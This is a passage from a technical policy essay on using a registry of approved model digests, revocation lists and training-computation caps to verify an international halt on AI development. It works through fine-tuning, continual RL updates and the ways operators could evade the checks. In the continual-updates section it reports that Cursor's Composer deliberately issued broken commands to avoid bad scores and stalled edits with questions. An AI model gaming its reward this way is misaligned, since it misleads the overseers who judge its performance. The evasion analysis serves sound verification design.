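A registry would avoid several of these problems. Its servers belong to a limited number of operators and run one loader, which can fetch a new list every few minutes. Because the registry lists what is allowed, the authority revokes an entry by leaving it off the next list, and revoked entries do not accumulate. Servers also have far more storage than the few kilobytes in a PC's firmware.

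Many old shims ignore the newer revocation rules because they predate them, and an outdated loader could do the same. The authority should therefore revoke old loaders as well as old models. The verifier can check for revoked loaders because each loader's digest appears in its attestation. Expiry dates also have to be enforced. A Microsoft certificate that signed many shims expired on 27 June 2026, but PCs still trust any program it signed unless dbx forbids it, because Secure Boot doesn't check the date.

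A clerical error can also make a revocation ineffective. Binarly's *From Trust to Trouble* reports that in 2022 the body that publishes dbx listed two vulnerable drivers by the wrong kind of hash, so PCs kept accepting them. The same mistake would be easy to make in a registry that holds both an ordinary SHA-256 digest and a tree digest for hashing on a GPU. The authority should test each revocation by trying to load the revoked file on a spare server.

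The loader must act on a revocation while the service is running. KServe's proposed check runs only when a pod starts, so a revoked model would stay in use at least until the next restart. A verified loader checks the current list at every swap, so it would block the next attempt to swap in a revoked adapter. It would also need to let replies in progress finish, then evict the copies already in accelerator and host memory. To replace a whole base model, the operator should first load the new one on spare servers, because a server in Kliukovkin's test took 40.7 minutes to download a 140-gigabyte model and start answering.

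An operator may also want to go back to an older version. Suppose version 8 of the law firm's adapter garbles dates and the firm asks for version 7 again. The quickest solution is to keep version 7 on the list, marked as replaced but still usable for 30 days. But if the firm had replaced version 7 because it leaked confidential names, the authority would want to prevent its return. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) describes attackers who exploit old signed programs on any machine that still trusts the vendor's certificate. A dishonest operator could similarly exploit an old model that is still approved.

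A version number would let the authority retire all older versions in a series at once. For example, if it required version 8 or later of the contract adapter, loaders would refuse versions 1 to 7 without separate revocations. If version 8 proved worse than version 7, the authority could reissue version 7's weights as version 9, with the same file digest and a new entry. Somebody would have to decide which files belong to the same series, because an operator could otherwise keep a revoked adapter by submitting it under a new name. The loader should therefore also refuse the revoked digests.

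### List size

A million 32-byte entries take up 32 megabytes, less than two copies of the law firm's adapter, so any server could hold the whole list. A thousand new entries in a day would add 32 kilobytes.

A server that should not see other operators' entries can use a Merkle proof instead. In a list of a million entries, the proof for one entry contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Proofs grow slowly with the size of the list, and one for an entry in Cloudflare's log of 5.5 billion would need 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes. A server with 2,000 adapters would hold 1.28 megabytes of proofs at the million-entry size, but every new version of the list changes the root, so the registry would have to send fresh proofs each time.

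The verifier may also want proof that a revoked digest is absent. If the registry sorts its entries before building the tree, it can show the two neighbouring entries that the digest would fall between. This takes two proofs, one for each neighbour, totalling 1,280 bytes.

The registry's host, like a ledger's operator, could show different readers different versions of the record, known as a split view. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which uses a Merkle log for the tools that AI agents call, notes that readers can detect tampering only if an outside party has kept the earlier roots. Each party to an agreement should therefore store every root and compare its copies with the other's.

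### When the registry fails

Public logs have had long periods of poor service. In the thread *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, a contributor wrote in April 2025 that neither of two promising new sets of logs had yet shown sufficient availability. But Cloudflare's figures for Nimbus2026 round to 100% uptime over 90 days, so an operator can run a reliable log at very large scale. A registry available 99.9% of the time would still be down for nearly nine hours a year.

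If machines stopped whenever they couldn't reach the registry, every hospital and bank that relied on the clusters would lose service for those nine hours. If machines could indefinitely keep using the last list they received, an operator could keep running a revoked model by cutting the connection. The grace period is therefore the longest time a dishonest operator could keep using a revoked model.

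Apple handles a smaller version of this problem by letting developers attach the notarization ticket to the program. A Mac without a network connection can check the attached ticket, and a connected one also asks Apple's servers. A registry could combine attached tickets with a staged response:

- For the first 24 hours, servers use the last list and admit new adapters that carry a signed ticket.
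- From then until the end of the seventh day, they keep serving what they have but admit nothing new.
- After seven days without a valid list, they stop.

These periods are illustrative, and a dangerous base model might justify a shorter one. Because the authority signs the list, the list can be delivered by any route. If the network failed for days, an inspector could carry the 32-megabyte list into the data centre on a disk.

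The seven-day limit also gives power to whoever controls the registry. If the United States hosted the only copy, it could shut down every declared cluster in China by withholding updates for a week, so China would be unlikely to sign that agreement. Each side could instead run its own copy, with both sides signing every list, but then either could refuse to sign, and a government accused of cheating could block the revocation of its own model. If one signature were enough to revoke, each government could switch off the other's commercial models. A compromise might let either side suspend an entry for a few days while inspectors investigated, with a limit on how many suspensions it could order in a year.

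## Fine-tuning, continual updates and what an approved hash does not show

When a loader finds the law firm's digest, b25f…9a, on the allowlist, the verifier learns that the server received exactly the bytes somebody approved. The match doesn't show what data or computation produced those bytes, or whether the same accelerators trained another model overnight. A hash of weights also can't show whether an operator is collecting an approved model's answers to train a new model elsewhere.

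The origin of the bytes matters most for adapters, because every new adapter comes from some training. If an agreement bans all training, customers lose fine-tuning. If it permits unlimited fine-tuning, an operator could improve an old model step by step through files that all pass the hash check. Ansari lists fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing models among the ways a developer can stay below a limit on training computation. The parties would have to decide how much fine-tuning to allow, and that depends on how much fine-tuning can improve a model.

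### What a small adapter can add

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, whereas LoRA training changes only the numbers in A and B. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, tests how much that restriction hurts performance. The company's researchers trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, then trained the same models by full fine-tuning. They tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) for every setting, so that a poor choice would not put either method at a disadvantage.

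One set of experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example texts. On two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning, high-rank adapters learned about as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank adapters kept pace until they ran out of capacity, then learned more slowly. Adapters also had to cover all the model's layers. Those that covered only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, did worse even with as many parameters.

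The other set used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. On mathematics problems, adapters of rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. Both methods also taught an eight-billion-weight Qwen model to check its own work and go back when it made a mistake.

Thinking Machines explains the result by counting information. Each attempt yields one reward, which carries about one bit, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B contains three million numbers, which take up six megabytes at two bytes each.

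LoRA also needs less computation. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token and LoRA takes

2N² + 6Nr

With N = 4,096 and r = 16, that is about 67% of the full amount. The saving comes from not calculating an update for W itself.

The reinforcement-learning experiments were limited to models with eight billion weights and problems whose answers a computer can check. The supervised experiments measured how well a model predicts text, not its skills. Thinking Machines also wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible, so it has an interest in the result. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a small reproduction on a model with four billion weights, reached the same conclusion for small datasets. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat the experiments with the company's training library.

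LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, so it is a poor substitute for pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a model. But a regime should assume that a small adapter can add most of what ordinary post-training adds. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts at problems, but its researchers did not test this.

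### Models that change several times a day

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. Each cycle, which includes releasing a new checkpoint and collecting users' responses, takes one and a half to two hours. Run continuously, that would produce 12 to 16 versions a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted 28% more of those it made.

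The cycle is short because the training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own recent behaviour. Once the weights change, the old data describes the previous version, so the company has to release the new one to get fresh data.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its larger coding model. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a cycle takes about five hours, which allows about 1,750 versions a year. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users, adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply.

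This is still unusual. GitHub said it had made several major updates to a similar feature in its Copilot assistant since the feature launched in February. But RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a guide for users of an open-source training framework, explains how to build a loop like Cursor's, so other companies can copy it.

A registry that accepts entries within a minute could keep up with either product. But each version is a complete new set of weights, so a registry that listed only models from the first day of the halt would reject the first update. If the operator also had to keep every version for later re-runs, a 140-gigabyte model replaced every five hours would add about 670 gigabytes of storage a day.

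The updates can also go wrong in ways that small tests may miss. Cursor's engineers discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided bad scores. Later it began asking users questions to put off risky edits, and the rate of editing fell until the engineers changed the reward. If an authority compared each version only with the one before, it could approve hundreds of seemingly harmless changes that add up to a large drift. It should also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the model on the first day of the halt.

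### Reinforcement learning on inference servers

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is ordinary inference. One group of accelerators, the samplers, generates attempts at problems, while another, the learner, computes new weights and sends them to the samplers. An inspector who watched only the samplers would see servers running inference.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, according to Thinking Machines. If the samplers had reloaded the model after every step, they would have loaded 10,400 sets of weights. On declared inference hardware, a verified loader would reject the second set because its digest would not be on the approved list. The registry would therefore interrupt this kind of training even though it cannot detect training.

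An operator could respond by generating all the attempts with one approved model. That makes learning harder, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Learning is still possible, though, because Thinking Machines' training formula corrects for differences between the sampler's probabilities and the learner's.

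The operator could also send the samplers a new adapter at each step instead of a new model. At six megabytes each, 10,400 rank-1 adapters would total 62 gigabytes. If the registry took one minute to accept each adapter, the delays would total just over a week. Automatic registration of small adapters, which is convenient for the law firm, would also let this training run proceed through the normal approval process.

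### Weights that change during use

A registry is designed for weights that somebody saves to a file and submits before use. Some methods use new weights without anyone making or submitting a file. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that produces the weights of another network, could read a customer's contract and produce an adapter for it on the spot. Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model is working on a request.

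Researchers at Baseten, a company that sells inference services, explored whether a model could learn from feedback as people used it by continually merging rank-1 adapters into it on the same GPUs that serve it (Baseten, 2025). This was research, not a commercial service, but it would be the hardest practice for a registry to handle, because each merge would move the weights in memory further from the ones whose digest the loader logged.

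Small changes can also add up to a large one. A single rank-1 adapter can alter a matrix only in a very restricted way, but a sum of k such changes can have rank k:

W′ = W + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₖaₖ

Here each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. After 4,096 rank-1 merges into a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the total change could be any matrix of that size. If each adapter instead replaces the last one on an unmodified base, only one rank-1 change is in force at a time. The rule against accumulating merges is therefore more important than the rule on the size of any one adapter.

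The parties could allow weights to change during a conversation if the engine restored a clean copy afterwards, as it would after an ordinary merge. Hashes taken on the GPU at random times between conversations would show whether it had done so. For a hypernetwork, the registry could list the network's digest, limit the rank and scale of the adapters it produces, and require the loader to log each adapter. This would approve a family of untested adapters, so it would be sensible to allow it only for low-risk uses.

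### How European guidelines and a draft treaty treat fine-tuning

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explained that a modified model never counts as new if the original provider made the change. The model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and every later version the provider makes belongs to the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, gives the same interpretation, including for fine-tuning after release.

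A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others. Training the small adapter in the earlier example used about 1/80,000 of the lower figure.

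The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold, and that companies above it need to document only their own changes. The guidelines are not legally binding. The amount of computation is also an uncertain guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge report that they have seen institutions fine-tune open models and quickly alter their capabilities, even without especially large datasets.

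These rules determine who must write documents, so their leniency is understandable. They would not work as the definition of a model under a halt, because a developer could update its own model for years and it would legally remain the same model. A registry has the opposite problem, since changing one byte creates a new entry. A workable agreement needs to let a model keep its family name across updates while giving each version its own digest.

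MIRI's draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence counts fine-tuning as training, along with reinforcement learning and any other learning process that changes a model's weights. Test-time training would presumably count too. A hypernetwork that produces an adapter in a single pass might not, because nothing is optimised during that pass.

For models that existed before the agreement, the draft bans any further training run above 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for new models. For runs between 10²² and 10²³ operations, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only listed techniques. Below 10²², developers need no approval or oversight.

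The draft also prohibits clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need just over seven days to perform 10²² operations, 73 days for 10²³ and two years for 10²⁴. An unmonitored group could therefore do a lot of fine-tuning but not quickly train a frontier model.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* bases its choice of limits on uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous model would need. Any fixed limit also loosens with time, because the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, according to an estimate MIRI cites. At that rate, after three years 10²³ operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁴. The draft agreement therefore restricts research on better training methods and allows officials to lower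 the thresholds. According to Ansari, developers can also make up for less training with more inference, for example by having a model attempt a problem many times.

None of this is law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, still presents the text as an example of an agreement.

### Five rules and two operators

A rule for fine-tuning has to let ordinary customers work while catching a patient operator who improves a model in small steps. Consider two illustrative cases:

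- A software firm has a thousand adapters for a base model with seven billion weights. It retrains each one monthly on ten million tokens, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. On average, it submits 33 new versions a day.
- A company updates one model with 100 billion weights every five hours. Each update trains on two billion tokens and takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

If each version is capped at 10²² operations, both operators comply, and the second uses only 12% of the cap on each update. Over a year, however, its updates total 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about half of MIRI's estimate for all of DeepSeek-R1's training.

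Lowering the cap to 10¹⁹ operations would still leave the software firm 25 times as much as it needs. It would block each of the larger company's updates, but the company could split an update into 120 smaller ones. It would also block reinforcement learning like Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment. If each of the 320,000 attempts was 1,000 tokens long, generating them and training on them would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about twice the cap, so the run could be split across two successive versions.

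**A cumulative cap.** Each registry entry could name its parent, the version from which training started. The computation that counts towards the cap is then

C(v) = c(v) + the sum of c(u) for every ancestor u

where c is the computation used to make one version. The model that existed at the start of the halt counts as zero. If two branches merge, the new version inherits the computation of both, and the formula counts any shared ancestor once.

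With a cap of 10²³ operations, the larger company could make 83 updates, which would take 17 days. The software firm trains each adapter separately from the same base, so their totals are not added together. Even if the firm trained each new version of an adapter on top of the last one for ten years, that adapter would accumulate fewer than 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The European guidelines are a partial precedent because, under them, providers should track computation over a model's whole life to see whether it crosses a threshold.

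This rule separates the two cases best, but only if the stated parent is the true one. Otherwise a company could submit its 84th update as a fresh start from the original model. Even with a true parent, a company could use distillation, training a new copy of the original model on an older model's answers. The new file would descend from the original but inherit much of what the older model had learned.

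The size limit should be a percentage of the base model's size, because larger models have larger adapters. A 34-megabyte adapter is about 0.2% of a 14-gigabyte model, and a two-gigabyte adapter is 0.5% of a model with 200 billion weights. A 1% limit would allow both and block the larger company's updates, which replace all the weights.

A cap on adapter size would do little against reinforcement learning, which can work with a rank-1 adapter that, for Llama-3.1-8B, is only 0.04% of the size of the base model. The cap is better at limiting how much an adapter can memorise. Thinking Machines cites research that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains around one bit per token. By that rough measure, a 100-megabyte adapter could hold the content of about 100 million tokens.

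Suppose each series of versions could add only one new version a week. This limit would not affect the software firm. The larger company would go from about 34 updates a week to one, although it could make each update bigger. A training run of 10,400 steps would take 200 years at one step a week.

An operator could avoid this by giving each step a different name. With a thousand registered series, it could load a thousand successive versions a week and finish the same run in ten and a half weeks. A firm-wide limit would prevent that, but a limit of, say, ten versions a day would be too low for the software firm's normal work.

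**Training receipts.** Software inside a TEE could train the adapter and sign a statement like the one proposed earlier for conversion programs. The statement would contain digests of the parent, the data, the training program and the finished adapter, and the number of operations. This would provide evidence of the adapter's parent, so a cumulative cap could work.

The software firm could get its receipts automatically if it trained on a cloud service that issued them. Customers who train on their own machines, or download adapters from a public site, would have no receipts. The authority might accept their adapters but set a much lower size limit and ban merging.

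A verifier could also re-run a sample of the training, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for declared work in general. One H100 at full speed would need about seven minutes to repeat the training for one of the firm's adapters, and 14 days for one of the larger company's updates. Matching the result exactly would be harder for training than for inference, as one of Cankaya's readers argued.

| Rule | A thousand small adapters | One model updated every five hours | How an operator might evade it |
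|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²² operations per version | Unaffected | Every update passes | Train in many steps |
| Cumulative cap of 10²³ | Unaffected | Stops after 83 updates | Name a false parent, or distil |
| Adapter no more than 1% of its base | Unaffected | Refused | Use reinforcement learning, which needs little space |
| One new version a week in each series | Unaffected | Slowed 34-fold | Spread one series over many names |
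| Attested training receipts | Automatic if trained on a suitable service | Makes a cumulative cap enforceable | Train on data from a hidden model |

The evidence favours a cumulative cap with receipts, plus a size limit for adapters without a receipt. A company that updates its whole model every few hours would have to update less often or switch to adapters. Given the modest gains that Cursor reported, that seems an acceptable trade-off for a halt.

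A receipt covers only one file, so an operator could produce perfect receipts for a thousand adapters and still use spare accelerators for something else. To address this, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They designed it around pre-training and say future agreements may also need to cover inference and post-training.

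Fine-tuning needs so little computation that the accounts of accelerator time would have to be very accurate. If the operator of the 200-server example cluster could not explain 1% of its accelerators' time, the unexplained time would equal 16 accelerators working continuously. Sixteen H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²³ operations in 73 days.
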